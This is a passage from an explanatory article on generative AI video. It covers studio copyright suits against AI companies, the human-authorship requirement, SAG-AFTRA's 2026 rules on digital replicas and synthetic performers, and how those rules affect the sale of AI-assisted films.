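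That second defence raises the question of who does the copying when a user types "Spider-Man". If the user does, the studios have to show that the company is responsible for its customers' infringement, and the Supreme Court made that harder in a March 2026 case about internet providers. The studios reply that they can still sue a company that deliberately promotes infringement under that ruling (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). MiniMax asked a court in April to throw out the claims against it. ByteDance would learn more about its legal position from a ruling in either case than it does from the pact.

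### Which parts of a generated film have an owner

Even a filmmaker who copies nobody may not own the result, because American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Because Thaler listed no human author, the appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute.

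The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that using AI to assist a person's creativity doesn't affect copyright, but that copyright doesn't cover material if no person had enough control over its expression. Prompts alone didn't give enough control with the tools generally available in January 2025. For example, a user might ask for a punch, but the model determined the angle of the arm.

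Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's view in court. He used more than 600 Midjourney prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the Office refused to register it. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he compares the software to a camera and cites a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case that upheld copyright in a photograph. The comparison fits some users better than others. A portrait photographer can pose the sitter and arrange the light, but someone who rewrites a prompt 600 times may mostly be rejecting pictures until a good one turns up.

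In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, the government asked the court to rule in its favour. The case was still open in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen wins, people who make films alone will own considerably more of their work.

Under the current guidance, a film breaks up into parts with different owners, or none:

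| Part of the film | What copyright protects | What a rival could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Script written by a person | The dialogue and the detailed story | The general idea |
| Character drawn or photographed by a person, then run through a model | The person's design, as far as viewers can still see it in the result | Details the model added |
| Edited sequence of generated clips | The creative choice and order of the clips | Any single clip |
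| Raw clip made from a prompt alone | Nothing | The whole clip |

The Office applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. It registered the text and arrangement but not the pictures. It later registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made entirely of AI-generated material, after first refusing it. The applicant had sent more evidence of what he controlled, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. Drawings, reference pictures and discarded edits are therefore worth keeping, since they may be a filmmaker's only evidence of authorship.

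The argument about Robinson's "2 line prompt" also matters for copyright. If he typed only two lines, he probably has no copyright in the fight. If he had staged a fight with friends and used that footage as a reference, he could claim the choreography and camera work that survived in the clip. If he used ByteDance's demonstration footage, as Aron Peterson suspects, that choreography and camera work belong to someone else.

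The Copyright Office's view of prompts may also need updating, because it was based on the tools of early 2025. Directors now have much finer control over Seedance's clips, and a clip looks more like a director's own work when the director can decide more of it in advance.

### What the actors' contract requires

SAG-AFTRA's current contract with the major studios runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Just over 91% of voters approved it in June, though fewer than one in five members voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The contract has very different rules for digital replicas, which use AI to copy real performers, and synthetic performers, which are AI-generated and depict nobody in particular.

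A studio owns any replica it makes of an actor for a film, but it needs the actor's consent to use the replica and usually has to pay again (SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024)). The new contract also applies these rules when the studio builds the replica from the film's footage without scanning the actor. This addition is important now that a video model can copy a face from a few photographs.

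The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several other changes. If an actor supplies a replica they already have, the studio must pay at least a performer's daily minimum, plus any residuals a live performance would have earned. Studios will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, but only for films that start shooting in July 2027 or later. They may still alter a performance without asking again if the change stays within the script the actor had by the day of the scene.

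The right to consent protects a star more than a beginner. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica. Tom Cruise can refuse and keep his part, but someone with two lines in a crowd scene probably can't.

The obvious example of a synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose promotion in 2025 alarmed actors. The union had been expected to demand that any producer using such a character pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Studios rejected this "Tilly Tax" because they considered the situation hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

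Instead, the studios agreed that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must first notify the union and bargain, and they must show that the synthetic performer adds that value over both a digital replica and an actor on camera. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's lost pay. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month.

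The contract does not define "significant additional value". A studio would have a decent case if the character is supposed to be artificial. Saving money looks like a much weaker argument, since a cheaper performance adds nothing that viewers can see, though an arbitrator might disagree. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty will deter studios. It may, especially in television, where a month's delay can wreck a schedule, but a film that spends a year in development could easily accommodate such a delay.

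The definition also has a gap. In the agents' summary, a synthetic is "not voiced by a natural person", so a generated face with an actor's voice seems to fall outside these rules, even if the model generates everything the audience sees. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* combines Grimes's voice with a generated body. A studio that did the same would still have to deal with the voice actor, but might not have to justify replacing the on-screen actor.

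The SAG-AFTRA contract binds only companies that have signed it, which leaves out ByteDance, a Chinese micro-drama producer or a fan with a laptop. It affects independent filmmakers indirectly, because union members may work only under a union contract. A director who wants to use even one member, or a member's replica, therefore has to sign. Paul Schrader's plan for a generated cast would remove that pressure if he also did without union voices, so the contract has the least influence on films that replace the most actors with AI.

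Micro-dramas, the format in which AI has clearly displaced actors in China, get little attention. If a major studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms.

### Three films, three answers

Someone who sells a film normally has to show the distributor that they own or have permission to use everything in it. Distributors also usually want errors and omissions insurance, which pays if somebody sues over copied material or an unauthorised likeness. A generated shot may have no owner, so that anyone can reuse it, and the same shot may also resemble somebody else's character closely enough to infringe.

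A hybrid film with union actors is the easiest to sell. Suppose a director shoots an actress on a soundstage and generates the corridor behind her with AI, as Jason Zada plans to do for *Terrarium*. The production can own the script, the camera footage and the edit, and its contract with the actress covers her performance. The corridor may have no copyright of its own, but nobody can copy the whole shot without also copying the footage of her.

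The director still needs the actress's consent if he writes a new scene after the shoot and generates her performing it, because the scene goes beyond the script she had on the day. Zada, who rewrites constantly, would be wise to settle the script before the shoot. He may also have to tell an insurer which model he used for each shot, which will be awkward for a studio that has unofficially tolerated Seedance.

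A solo-made film with invented characters can also be sold, but the buyer gets less copyright protection. The filmmaker owns the script, any voices and music they recorded, and the creative choices in the edit. They can object if a pirate uploads the complete film, because the upload copies all of those, but it is much harder to stop a rival from copying a single generated shot, such as one of a castle.

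Owning the copyright in a character matters most when the buyer wants sequels and toys. Kavan Cardoza hopes that a studio will turn *The Chronicles of Bone* into a film, but nobody owns Robin Hood or Peter Pan, so much of what he has to sell is his own version of them. He photographs himself in costume, which helps because viewers can still recognise his three-faced mask in the generated character. If he bought the mask, though, its design may belong to whoever made it. If he had made a character from a prompt alone, a studio would have little to buy except the story around it.

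The actors' contract doesn't affect a filmmaker who uses no union performers. He must still avoid generating a recognisable person by accident, and it isn't practical to check a hundred background faces for resemblance to real people. Insurers may accept the risk of an accidental likeness more readily for a web series than for a cinema release.

A viewer's remix of a studio film is the hardest to sell. Copyright gives the studio control over new versions of its work, and an improved ending to *Game of Thrones* is a new version even if its plot is original. American law also denies copyright to any part of a work that uses earlier material unlawfully, so the viewer may own almost none of the remix. A parody has a better chance of counting as fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Replacing Lupita Nyong'o with Sydney Sweeney also raises the issue of Sweeney's likeness.

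A studio is unlikely to find out about a remix someone watches alone at home. The remix becomes a target when it attracts an audience, as Cardoza's Batman film did. A licensed service like the one Disney has arranged with TikTok solves this problem for the material it covers, but it only lets fans play with the characters, and they can't sell the resulting film elsewhere.

### Can a filmmaker use the tool without copying anyone?

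Enthusiasts reply that filmmakers can use video models without taking anyone's face or characters. Rupert Wainwright's film about a third-century saint needs no studio's permission, and a director can hire actors and ask for their consent. Most of the filmmakers who have announced serious projects never wanted to use characters like Spider-Man. Their reply is a complete answer to the objection about likenesses and a good answer to the one about characters.

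A filmmaker who copies nobody still faces the objection to the training data. If a model learned from other people's films, it uses what it learned in every clip, including one of a saint. The company that made the tool may have copied thousands of people, and filmmakers can't check because ByteDance hasn't disclosed what it trained Seedance on.

American courts have not settled whether such training is legal. In 2025 two federal judges ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books, but they disagreed about why. William Alsup compared training an AI to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because it played down the harm to the market for the originals, and said he ruled for Meta only because of the evidence before him, according to Jenifer Wallis of the law firm Munck Wilson. Chhabria wrote that the companies would find a way to pay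 for the material if it was as necessary as they said.

Under Chhabria's reasoning, ByteDance's defence gets weaker the more harm the studios can show to their market. The defence would therefore be weaker if Rhett Reese was right in February that generated films will replace Hollywood's than if Heather Anne Campbell was right that the results are garbage.

A model trained only on licensed footage would remove most of the studios' objection. It would help actors less, because studios generally own the films and would collect the licensing fee. Under the new contract, a studio that sells its performances to an outside company to train a commercial AI system must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, discuss whether the actors should get a share. The union can't veto the sale, and the clause doesn't cover a studio that trains a model for its own use.
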